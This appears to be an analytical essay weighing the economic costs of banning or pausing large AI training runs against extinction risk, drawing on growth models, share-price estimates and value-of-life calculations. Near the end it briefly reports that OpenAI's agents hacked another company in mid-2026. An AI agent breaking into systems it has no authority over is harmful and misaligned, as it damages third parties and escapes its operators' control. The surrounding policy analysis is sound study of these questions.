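Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's abilities. They still expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers written by leading AI agents.

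Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine, where clinical trials delay new drugs. They complain that people usually stop at pointing out such obstacles, when they should go on to ask whether testing could be made faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations. If it could, a government that banned large training runs could remove obstacles to existing AI and so recover some of the growth it gave up.

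Kapoor and colleagues don't estimate how much growth a ban would give up, and they criticise people who treat slower AI progress as the main protection against AI's dangers. But if they are right about the pace of change, a short ban would give up less growth than the growth models imply.

However, slow adoption doesn't always mean that a ban would give up little growth. Suppose hospitals take ten years to put a new model to full use, and can start on each model as soon as it appears. A two-year ban would then delay the full benefits of the next model from year ten to year twelve. The hospitals would lose as much from the delay as they would if adoption were fast, but they would lose it later. They would lose little if they were so busy introducing existing AI that the new model would have had to wait anyway.

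Many businesses probably have such a backlog, since few use AI heavily yet. Programmers have less of one because they take up new tools within months. A ban of two or three years would therefore probably slow growth more at software companies than at hospitals. A ban of twenty years would slow it a great deal at both, since businesses would eventually run out of new ways to use the same models.

### Would stopping AI come to mean stopping growth?

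Supporters of a ban often say that they favour technology and economic growth but would make an exception for AI because of its unusual risks. Some opponents reply that this position will get harder to defend. If AI learns to do most human work, including research, it will eventually drive most new technology and most improvement in living standards, so stopping it would stop most growth. On this view, proposing a pause now is like proposing in 1880 to pause electricity, a single technology that many later ones depended on.

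AI would account for 60 percent of growth if it raised the growth rate from 2 to 5 percent, and 93 percent if it raised the rate to 30 percent. The argument is therefore correct if AI brings anything close to explosive growth. It is weak if Acemoglu is right, because AI would then account for only about 7 percent of growth.

The comparison with electricity is a weaker argument against a ban than it first seems. A ban on large training runs would resemble a rule in 1880 that let people build any number of generators of existing designs, but no better ones. That rule would have held the economy back badly, because the generators of 1880 were primitive. Today's AI can already prove major theorems and write most kinds of software, so a similar rule now would leave people with a more useful technology than those generators. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment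 Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI with electricity, but to argue that a technology can transform society without being a superintelligence.

The case against a ban is strongest if the ban is permanent. A two-year ban would only delay the growth, even if AI would have accounted for nearly all of it. In that case, a permanent ban would halt nearly all growth, a sacrifice no modern society has made deliberately.

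### What would a pause do to share prices?

Few people have tried to estimate the cost of a ban or a pause directly. McCluskey published one estimate in May 2026, partly out of concern for his own investments. In his scenario, job losses and accidents alarm governments in late 2027, and an international agency severely restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90 percent, and AI capabilities advance at a fifth of their usual speed.

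The model predicts an immediate fall of 27.8 percent in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The index recovers partly as panic fades, and is down 17.6 percent after a year. Companies that develop leading AI models lose 69 percent of their value at first, and chip companies lose 56 percent. Companies outside AI lose 12 percent but regain almost all of it within a year. The revenue that the AI sector loses up to 2040 has a present value of $112 trillion.

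These figures depend on a very optimistic forecast. McCluskey assumes that investors in 2028 would expect economic growth to rise to 30 percent a year by 2040 if there were no pause. AI revenue would then reach about $200 trillion a year, well above the world's present output. An investor who expected growth of 3 or 4 percent would expect a pause to forgo much less.

In the model, regulation also continues after the pause and holds AI progress to half its unrestricted speed. This assumption has a much larger effect than the pause does.

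| Change to McCluskey's assumptions | Immediate fall in the S&P 500 |
|---|---|
| None | 27.8% |
| The pause lasts one year | 27.5% |
| The pause lasts four years | 29.6% |
| Later progress runs at 75 percent of unrestricted speed | 24.5% |
| Later progress runs at 30 percent of unrestricted speed | 30.3% |
| Most near-term value comes from existing models | 22.2% |
| Most near-term value needs new training runs | 31.2% |

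Quadrupling the length of the pause barely changes the result. Before discounting, the AI sector loses about $1.8 trillion of revenue during the two years of the pause, out of a total of about $543 trillion by 2040. More than half of the total comes in 2039 and 2040. In McCluskey's model, revenue in 2040 is only 13 percent of what it would have been without a pause, whereas it would be half if the pause had only delayed revenue growth by two years.

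The $112 trillion is therefore mostly an estimate of what lasting regulation would cost. It also measures lost sales, which may exceed lost output because people who spend more on AI may spend less on other things. Share prices are also a poor measure of growth, because they depend on interest rates. McCluskey expects rates of about 7 percent in 2029 with a pause and 11 percent without one, and lower rates support share prices. The market could therefore fall by less than investors' profit expectations.

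The estimate is more useful for predicting the political response. A fall of more than a quarter would hurt tens of millions of people with pensions and savings in the stock market, and McCluskey expects this to create moderate pressure to weaken the pause. He does not oppose a pause, and would probably support one by the time it became politically feasible.

### What would customers lose?

Gan measures the value of AI services to customers, which is closer to what people would miss. Under the policies in this calculation, a company first uses all its compute for safety research for up to a year. By then it has more chips, so it can follow its original path of development with a smaller share of its compute and use the rest for safety research and customers.

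The strictest version gives customers nothing until development is complete in month 30. They lose all the value of the first two years, but only 13 percent of the value over five years, because AI becomes much more useful and chips keep multiplying. In Gan's scenario, five years of AI services at full speed are worth 13.65 times as much as the first two years, so losing those two years removes only about 7 percent of the total.

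The version that gives up the least loses 4.1 percent of the five-year value, on Gan's main assumption about how productive safety research is. In this version, the company works only on safety for seven and a half months, then uses 21 percent of its compute to improve its models, 40 percent for safety and 39 percent for customers. Customers still lose about half of the first two years' value. If development at full speed would take 36 months instead of 18, the strictest version gives up 43 percent of the five-year value, because customers then get nothing until month 48.

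These policies take compute away from customers. A ban on training could leave all the chips serving customers, which would hurt them less at first. But Gan's policies delay development by a year at most, and many supporters of a ban want a much longer halt. The figures also cover only AI services, so they leave out what better AI might do for the rest of the economy. They are best taken as evidence that a delay of about a year can be painful in the short run yet give up only a small share of the value over a longer period.

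### The value of a little more growth

Another approach is to put a price on each year of lost growth. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, the economist Matt Clancy asks what it would be worth if American income per person grew by 2.1 percent instead of 2 percent for one year, then went back to growing at 2 percent.

American output is about $90,000 per person, so an extra 0.1 percent is $90. The country keeps that gain afterwards, because later technology builds on a slightly better starting point. The average American is about 40 and will work for another 25 years or so. For 340 million people, the gain in income is

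$90 × 25 × 340 million = $765 billion

Clancy then adds health. Life expectancy in the United States has been rising by about 0.1 years each year. Growth of 2.1 percent is 5 percent faster than growth of 2 percent, so Clancy assumes that life expectancy also improves 5 percent faster that year, which gives each person an extra 0.005 years, or 1.8 days. The American health department's lowest estimate of the value of a year of life is $282,000. The gain in health is therefore

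0.005 × $282,000 × 340 million ≈ $479 billion

Together the two gains come to about $1.2 trillion. Clancy acknowledges several shortcuts, such as ignoring people not yet born and not discounting benefits that arrive later. *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), a calculator from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder where Clancy works, addresses these by projecting the economy over 300 years. It then calculates how much cash, paid today, would make people equally well off without the extra growth. With its default settings, it also gives $1.2 trillion.

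Clancy was arguing for faster progress and did not discuss pausing AI. Krier (2026) applied the estimate to a pause, which he thinks would forgo enormous value, keep more people in poverty and delay medical advances. He accepts that a pause might be worth considering in some circumstances, but says the standard of evidence for one "should obviously be pretty high".

Krier does not say how much a pause would reduce growth, and the estimated loss depends almost entirely on that. If a two-year ban kept American growth at 2 percent when it would have been 5, the country would lose 3 points each year, or 6 in total. That is 60 times Clancy's 0.1 points, so multiplying his estimate by 60 gives a loss of $72 trillion, more than twice the country's annual output. With the upper end of Acemoglu's forecast, the loss is $3.6 trillion. Multiplying this way would be misleading for explosive growth, because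 an extra $90 is worth less to people who are already many times richer.

About two fifths of Clancy's total comes from longer lives, and AI may not affect lifespans in the same way as it affects income. A boom in software or data centres could raise growth sharply without extending lives, and a medical breakthrough could save many lives while adding little to output. Clancy also assumes that a gain in output is permanent. If developers could quickly catch up after a ban, the loss would shrink over time and the method would overstate it.

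### Can developers catch up afterwards?

When a ban ends, progress might resume at its old rate, leaving AI behind by the full length of the ban. Or developers might quickly catch up to where they would have been without it. *Cruxes for overhang*, an analysis from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, predicts something in between.

Gan's model gives an example. It assumes that compute doubles every six months whether or not anyone is training, and that research speed rises with the square root of compute. After a 12-month pause there is four times as much compute, so research restarts at twice its original speed. If development would have taken 18 months, the time it takes after the pause is

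ln(1 + 1.83 ÷ s) ÷ 0.0578 months

where s is the speed of research at the restart compared with its speed before the pause. The two constants come from the 18-month path and the growth of compute. Without a pause s is 1, which gives 18 months. With s = 2 the answer is 11.2 months, so development ends at month 23.2. A pause of 12 months has delayed it by only 5.2.

Suppose growth rises from 2 to 30 percent a year when development ends. A full 12-month delay would leave output 24 percent lower at every later date, while a 5.2-month delay would leave it about 11 percent lower. The chips that accumulate during the pause therefore prevent more than half of the loss that a full delay would cause.

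This depends on companies continuing to buy chips that they can't use for large training runs. Some would, to serve more customers or prepare for the restart, but compute would probably grow more slowly than before. The same equations show what happens if compute growth slows during the pause and then returns to its old pace.

| Compute during a 12-month pause | Research speed at the restart | Development ends in month | Delay |
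|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 2 times | 23.2 | 5.2 months |
| Doubles once | 1.4 times | 26.4 | 8.4 months |
| Doesn't grow | Unchanged | 30 | 12 months |

There are other reasons to doubt that developers would catch up completely. AI Impacts points out that companies learn from each generation of models how to build the next. A run of 10^28 FLOP would probably go better if the company had done one of 10^27 the year before. New models also bring in revenue, attract investors and researchers, produce useful data and help with the research itself. A ban would reduce all of these benefits. Gan's model includes AI's help with research but leaves out the pause's effect on investment, so its estimated delay of 5.2 months is probably too short.

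### Faster progress after a ban could be more dangerous

The more growth developers can recover after a ban, the faster AI has to advance when the ban ends. Many people in AI safety, including some who support slowing AI down, worry about this overhang.

A quick restart would give companies less time to test each model before building a stronger one, and governments less time to respond. AI Impacts believes late months are more useful to safety researchers than early ones. If so, a ban that adds a year early on but removes several months at the end could be a net loss for safety.

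Gan's calculation shows that a faster restart can be safer. The model separates the danger of keeping an AI system in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one. If the danger of each move does not depend on speed, catching up quickly is safer because people spend fewer months with powerful systems that nobody fully understands. In that case, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, even if safety researchers learn nothing from it. The same pause would raise the chance if it began after about month 13, because the system in use during the pause would already be dangerous.

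This result would not hold if moving faster made each step much more dangerous, which Gan acknowledges is possible. The assumption that speed doesn't affect the danger of each step seems doubtful for a company that has to catch up with rivals. Its staff would be under pressure to skip tests, and a warning sign in one model might come too late to affect the next.

Governments could reduce the overhang by ending the ban gradually. AI Impacts suggests that a limit on training compute should perhaps rise slowly instead of disappearing on a fixed date. A gradual end would make the restart safer but recover less of the growth. Slower chip production has the same effect, since it limits how far and how suddenly developers can catch up. An early and unplanned end to the ban, for instance because a court strikes it down or a rival is found to be cheating, would recover the most growth but allow the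 least preparation.

If a ban never ended and nobody could evade it, overhang would not matter, because developers could never use the chips and methods they had accumulated, and none of the lost growth would be recovered. The loss would increase each year, reaching 45 percent of output after twenty years if new AI would have brought annual growth of 5 percent.

A fixed limit would not prevent new AI for that long, however, because training the same AI takes less compute over time. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would delay AI that takes 10^28 FLOP to train with today's methods by only about 4 to 8.4 years. If developers could otherwise have trained that AI immediately, output would end up 11 to 22 percent lower if the AI raised annual growth to 5 percent, or 67 to 90 percent lower if it raised growth to 30 percent. Governments could prolong the delay by restricting research or lowering the limit,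 but they would then forgo more growth.

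## What level of risk would justify the loss?

To decide whether a ban is worth the growth it forgoes, a government has to weigh extra income against the chance that everyone dies. Governments already make such comparisons on a smaller scale, for instance when they decide how much to spend on safer roads. Economists and philosophers have applied similar methods to AI, and the highest chance of extinction they find acceptable ranges from a fraction of 1 percent to more than 90 percent, mostly because they make different assumptions about what people value.

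### Comparing income with survival

An extra $1,000 helps a person living on $5,000 a year far more than one living on $500,000. Economists say that utility, the benefit a person gets from income, rises more slowly as income grows. Risk aversion, written γ (gamma), measures how fast the benefit of extra income shrinks. If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of utility. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, so utility approaches an upper limit.

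Economists estimate the value of a life from the extra pay people want for taking small risks. If 1,000 workers each accept $10,000 to do a job that will kill one of them, together they value that life at $10 million. American government agencies use about this figure. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, it comes to $250,000 per year of life, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year.

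Discounting gives less weight to benefits that arrive later. At 3 percent a year, a benefit 100 years from now counts about a twentieth as much as the same benefit today. The discount rate can reflect impatience, or the chance that people will die before the benefit arrives.

### How much risk could faster growth justify?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, combined these ideas in two models. In the simpler one, each year of using AI raises people's consumption by a percentage g, but also brings a chance δ (delta) that AI kills everyone. People should go on using it as long as

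δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, about 6 in the United States today. Suppose g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent, a figure Jones made up for illustration. The left side is then 6 percent, so people should use the AI. As they get richer, extra income matters less to them and v rises. They should stop when it reaches 10.

With γ = 1, v rises so slowly that consumption grows 55-fold before people should stop using the AI. That takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction over that time is 33 percent. With γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57 percent higher and the total risk is 4 percent. If the risk is 2 percent a year, δ × v is 12 percent from the start, so they shouldn't use the AI at all.

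Jones's second model is closer to the choice between building AI and banning it forever. Society either never builds it or accepts a single chance of extinction when it does. The highest acceptable chance is

1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with safe AI)

Welfare here is the discounted total of everyone's utility in all future years. With γ = 2, Jones's assumptions make a person's utility in a year equal to 7 − 1 ÷ c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. The effective discount rate is 2 percent, half of it from a 1 percent yearly chance of dying. If growth is 2 percent without AI and 10 percent with it, the totals are

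without AI: 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02) = 325

with AI: 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 341.7

Growth five times as fast raises welfare from 325 to 341.7, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325 ÷ 341.7, or 4.9 percent. The welfare gain is only 5 percent because the average American already gets six sevenths of the utility that unlimited wealth could bring. Even if AI made everyone infinitely rich overnight, the acceptable risk would be only 7.1 percent.

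If γ = 1, utility has no upper limit, so people could accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite wealth. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a higher γ.

The same formula gives a cutoff for each of the growth rates that economists have forecast. (Jones uses 1.01 in place of 1, which gives 35 percent at 10 percent growth.)

| Growth with AI, up from 2% | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
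|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 3.5% | 9.7% | 3.8% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 18% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 36% | 10% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 30% | 67% | 14% | 6.3% | 2.3% |

A forecast of explosive growth changes the acceptable risk less than it changes the forgone output. With γ = 2, raising the growth forecast from 5 to 30 percent only doubles the acceptable risk. The value of γ matters more. Economists estimate it from ordinary decisions about work and saving, and nobody knows whether those estimates apply to a gamble with everyone's life.

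The acceptable risk is also higher for poor people than for rich people, because poor people gain more from extra income. Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would consider extinction much worse, and counting it that way would lower every figure in the table.

### Longer lives and shorter bans

The results change dramatically if AI also helps people live longer. Suppose it halves the yearly chance of dying from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200. With γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, welfare with AI becomes

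7 ÷ 0.015 − 1 ÷ (0.015 + 0.10) ≈ 458

and the acceptable risk rises from 4.9 to 29 percent. With γ = 3 it rises from 1.9 to 26.5 percent. Extra years don't run into the ceiling that limits the value of extra income, because a rich person's second century can be as good as the first. A forecast of economic growth therefore leaves out what could be the largest benefit of AI. But people would have to believe that AI would really double lifespans, and faster growth alone is weak evidence of that.

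These figures compare building AI with never building it. Most supporters of a ban want to build it eventually, and Jones accepts that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be lowered. In the second model with γ = 2, delaying the rise from 2 to 10 percent growth by ten years reduces welfare by only 1.6 percent. A ten-year ban is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about 1.6 percentage points, for example from 5 percent to 3.4 percent.

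If AI would also halve death rates, waiting ten years would reduce welfare by 5.8 percent. A ten-year ban could then never be worthwhile if the initial risk were only 5 percent. Whether AI would lengthen lives can therefore determine whether a temporary ban is justified, as well as a permanent one.

### How much should people pay for safety?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that developers will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. At $10 million per life, a person should be willing to pay

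1% × $10 million = $100,000

to avoid a 1 percent chance of death. That is more than American output per person, about $85,000 a year. If the danger will come within the next 10 to 20 years, Jones calculates that paying 5 to 10 percent of income each year could be reasonable.

Spending is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk, however. Jones allows for this with the formula

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

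Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones suggests it is at least 0.01. The value of remaining life is about $10 million, or 180 years of consumption for an average American, who consumes about $56,000 a year. If the risk is 1 percent, multiplying effectiveness, risk and the value of life gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so spending about 1.8 percent of GDP a year would be justified.

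Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, including risks from 0 to 2 percent. Spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was worthwhile in 65 percent of them, and the best amount averaged 8.1 percent. In a third of the simulations, the best amount was nothing, usually because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. None of these results counts future generations. By comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the death rate was about 0.3 percent.

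The same value of life gives a rough estimate of how much risk a ban would have to remove to justify its cost, though this doesn't make a ban the best way to reduce risk. By Clancy's method, a two-year ban would cost $72 trillion if American growth would otherwise have risen from 2 to 5 percent. That is about $210,000 per person, which people would pay to avoid a 2.1 percent chance of death. If growth instead matched the upper end of Acemoglu's forecast, the ban would have to remove a risk of only 0.1 percent. The 2.1 percent figure is probably too high, since an extra dollar is worth less to richer people.

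### Where a limit of 0.28 percent comes from

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much stricter conclusion. They compare ordinary growth of 1.75 percent a year with 30 percent under an AI that has taken over the main economic decisions. They tie fast growth to a takeover because they think slow human decisions would otherwise limit it. With γ = 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, they find that society should develop such an AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent.

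The table based on Jones's model shows 14 percent for the same growth rate and risk aversion. The gap comes mainly from the value placed on a life, and little of it from small differences in discounting and ordinary growth. Jones chooses the utility function so that, whatever γ is, a year of life is worth six years' consumption, as in American policy. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. A year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, or around $17 million at the $40,000 consumption figure Jones used in 2023. If they used Jones's value of six and kept all their other inputs, the limit would rise from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

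Their choice also exaggerates the effect of risk aversion, because raising γ makes life more valuable as well as making extra income less valuable.

| γ | Implied value of a year of life, in years' consumption | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner argue that humanity may have more reason to fear extinction than individuals have to fear death, because births can make up for ordinary deaths. That could justify valuing humanity's survival more than people value their own lives, but it wouldn't show that 430 is the right number. Their main calculation also leaves out the possibility that AI would lengthen lives. If successful AI cut the yearly chance of dying by half a percentage point, lowering the effective discount rate from 3 to 2.5 percent, the limit would be about 17 percent even with their value of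 a life.

Unlike Jones, they consider an AI that behaves well at first and causes extinction later. With the same inputs, society could accept certain extinction as long as it was at least 196 years away. This strange result comes from discounting at 3 percent a year, which gives everything after year 196 only 0.28 percent of the total weight. Losing all of it is therefore no worse than a 0.28 percent chance of losing everything now.

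Even in their least cautious results, with γ = 1, people should give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. But if consumption then grew by 30 percent a year, it would return to its old level in about seven years. Delaying that growth by seven years would leave people no worse off than the cut would, so a seven-year ban would be worthwhile if it removed the whole risk.

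Nobody can measure the actual risk to compare it with these limits. Jones's 2025 paper cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. Growiec and Prettner list estimates by prominent people that range from under 0.01 percent to over 95 percent. In Jones's model, a 5 percent risk would justify a permanent ban if γ is 2 and AI brings growth of 10 percent, but not if AI also doubles life expectancy.

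### The people who would die waiting

Bostrom (2026) takes the argument about longer lives furthest, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He points out that everyone now alive will die anyway if nobody builds superintelligence, and so compares building it to a dangerous operation on a patient with a fatal heart condition.

The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 percent a year, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. Building it immediately would increase the average person's expected lifespan if the chance x that it killed everyone satisfied

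(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below 97 percent would be acceptable. If AI instead added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

A simpler sum gives the price of waiting one year. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is a little over 0.7 percent of the world's population. If AI would end these deaths, a year's delay must reduce the chance that AI kills everyone by at least 0.7 percentage points to save more of the people now alive than it costs. (The figure is slightly lower if a large risk remains afterwards, since some of those who die waiting would have died in the catastrophe.)

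| Assumption about AI | Fall in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| It would end nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived | 0.7 points |
| It would do so ten years after it arrived | About 0.7 points |
| It would prevent half of all deaths | 0.35 points |
| It has a one in five chance of ending nearly all deaths | 0.14 points |
| Only a tenth of people would get the treatments | 0.07 points |
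| Each person it saves would live 10 more years, while a catastrophe would cost the average person 40 | 0.18 points |
| It would prevent no deaths | Any fall at all |

A slow rollout doesn't reduce the loss from waiting, because with a year's delay these deaths would still end a year later. The loss depends mainly on how many deaths AI would eventually prevent and how much longer those people would live.

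Bostrom also calculates how long to wait if safety research gradually lowers the risk. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and research is slow. Waiting is pointless if research achieves almost nothing, and a short wait is enough if it succeeds quickly. Discounting generally favours a longer wait, because it reduces the value of the centuries that AI might add to people's lives. If life after superintelligence would also be much better, people have more reason to hurry.

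These delays are probably too short. To match a life expectancy of 40 years, Bostrom gives everyone a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, more than three times the current rate. Suppose the initial risk is 20 percent and research removes a tenth of what remains each year. The first year of waiting then cuts the risk by 2 points. At Bostrom's death rate, deaths during that year offset about 2 points, so there is little reason to wait. At the actual death rate, they offset only about 0.6 points, and waiting remains worthwhile for about ten years. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so the best delay would be somewhat shorter than that, but still much longer than Bostrom's assumption implies.

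### What Bostrom's sum leaves out

During a ban, doctors could still lengthen lives with ordinary research and existing AI, and MIRI's draft treaty allows exemptions for medical technology. If these prevented a third of deaths in that time, a third of the benefit Bostrom expects from superintelligence would no longer be a reason to build it quickly. An AI disaster could also be worse than death, for example if a few people used AI to rule everyone else permanently.

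The same arithmetic would also favour killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years, since 3 percent of 1,400 is 42, slightly more than 40. Few people would accept that. A defender could reply that Bostrom's gamble gives everyone the same chance, whereas this trade kills some people for the benefit of others. But that reply relies on a principle of fairness that the arithmetic doesn't contain.

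The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts people's wellbeing and mostly ignores their preferences. Haggstrom expects most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for living to 1,000. Many also care about what happens to humanity after they die. He would want consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone took such a gamble.

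Consent matters because people's interests differ widely. A healthy 20-year-old loses little by waiting ten years for AI to become safer, while someone of 85 may lose their only chance of a much longer life. No single launch date would suit both. But a vote wouldn't necessarily favour caution, since poor, old and seriously ill people might reasonably prefer to take the risk.

### Should governments wait until they know more?

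The value of waiting also depends on whether people can undo the harm. Suppose a technology is worth 10 if it is safe, but has a 5 percent chance of causing a loss of 100. Its expected value is

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

so adopting it immediately looks worthwhile. If society waits a year at a cost of 0.5, learns whether the technology is dangerous and adopts it only if it is safe, the expected value is 0.95 × 9.5, or about 9. Waiting is better, even though adopting the technology now would be better than never adopting it.

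Waiting has no benefit if people learn nothing in the meantime, or if society could withdraw the technology after a small loss of 5, in which case adopting it immediately would be worth 9.25. In the original example, a year's delay is worthwhile if it has more than about a 10 percent chance of revealing the danger.

As Jones summarises it, *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, shows that it can be best to delay a technology with large benefits and large costs if the costs are partly irreversible. Extinction is completely irreversible, so this is a strong reason for caution about any AI that might cause it. But it supports a ban only while people can expect to learn something useful from waiting.

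Stopping development may also prevent people from learning. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting from learning by doing. Over time, researchers may find problems in systems that people already use, but some dangers and benefits become visible only when developers build or deploy something more powerful.

Koh and Sanguanmoo model a company that decides how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The company may know more than the regulator, and it wants to expand more than society would like because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the company knows or wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case result. This limit caps how far the company can scale up in each period, and the regulator raises the cap faster or slower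 as evidence arrives.

The proof relies on the company being eager to move quickly. If such a company moves more slowly than the limit allows, it has probably learned something worrying, and its restraint benefits society too, so the regulator doesn't need to force it up to the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, of all the policies with this guarantee, the adaptive limit is the only one that never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later.

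A fixed ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would slow the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, since better training methods let legal runs produce more capable models. The pace would depend on how quickly training methods improve rather than on evidence about danger. An adaptive rule could raise the compute limit after good safety results and lower it after bad ones.

Koh and Sanguanmoo say that, with hindsight, the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause seems premature, because people have learned a great deal from more powerful models, which have not caused significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents hacked another company. The hack shows how quickly the evidence behind an adaptive limit can change, though it doesn't prove them wrong, since people survived it and learned from it.

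A government can't work out from their result how fast to go, as they acknowledge. The best speed could be zero for a while if even a small step might be fatal. Learning by doing is also useless if the first clear evidence of danger is the catastrophe itself, which is what supporters of a ban fear. Governments could handle the uncertainty more easily if the dangers became apparent gradually as models got larger.

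### Counting future generations

Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today and leaves the interests of future people for later work. In a 2013 paper that Haggstrom quotes, Bostrom gave future people so much weight that he valued cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point at 100 million lives or more. If AI would end all deaths, a year's delay would mean 62 million deaths that it could have prevented. By the 2013 standard, the delay would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk by only a millionth of a percentage point. If only people alive today count, the delay would have to reduce the risk by about 0.7 percentage points.

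Future people would also benefit from AI, so counting them increases the loss from a permanent ban. Growiec and Prettner estimate that, if natural disasters were the only threat, humanity could expect to survive for at least a few hundred thousand years. Suppose it survives for 200,000 years and every year counts equally. A ten-year ban delays the benefits of AI for at most 0.005 percent of that time, so even a tiny reduction in risk would justify it. But if AI would make life twice as good for the whole period, a permanent ban would give up half the possible value of the future, and only a risk above 50 percent would justify that.

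AI may not make such a lasting difference, however. If γ is 2 or more and AI doesn't lengthen lives, ordinary growth would eventually make future generations almost as well off as AI could. In that case, the less Jones discounts the future, the less risk is acceptable. With γ = 2, the acceptable risk in return for immediate infinite wealth falls from 7.1 percent at an effective discount rate of 2 percent to 0.7 percent at a rate of 0.1 percent.

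Longer lives reverse this too, because every later generation would have them. In one of Jones's examples with very little discounting, halving the death rate justifies an extinction risk of about 90 percent. That example allows the population to grow faster when people live longer. Jones also gives a simpler example in which the number of births stays the same and lifespans double. This doubles the total years lived, so a person who wanted to maximise that total could accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction.

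Philosophers disagree about whether people who may never exist should count at all. One objection to ignoring them is the non-identity problem, which *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* describes. If a couple could have either a child whose life would be barely worth living or a different child with a wonderful life, counting only the interests of existing people seems to allow either choice. Many people find this implication wrong, but a growing number of philosophers accept it, and others have devised versions of the view that avoid it.

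A government can give future people some weight without settling this dispute, because many existing people care about their descendants. Under the main assumptions of Jones's 2025 paper, valuing one future generation the size of the present one raises the best level of spending on safety from 15.8 percent of GDP a year to 29.5 percent.

### The price of a ban that might fail

All these calculations assume that a government can prevent or delay dangerous AI. Jones, like Growiec and Prettner, compares building AI with a world in which nobody builds it, and in Bostrom's main calculations society chooses the launch date. A real ban could fail because training became cheaper or a rival state cheated. People would still lose much of the growth if the ban held back ordinary companies while a secret programme went ahead.

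Suppose AI carries a 10 percent risk of extinction, and safety researchers could remove a quarter of that risk during a ten-year ban. The ban would lower the risk by 2.5 percentage points. In Jones's second model, with γ = 2 and growth rising to 10 percent, a reduction of only about 1.5 points would justify the ban. But if the ban has only a 40 percent chance of keeping dangerous AI from being built, and people forgo the growth either way, the expected reduction falls to 1 point and the ban does more harm than good.

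A failed ban would do much less harm if AI became available to everyone anyway, because people would then get the growth along with the risk. If the ban drove development into secret projects with weaker safety measures, it would do more harm.
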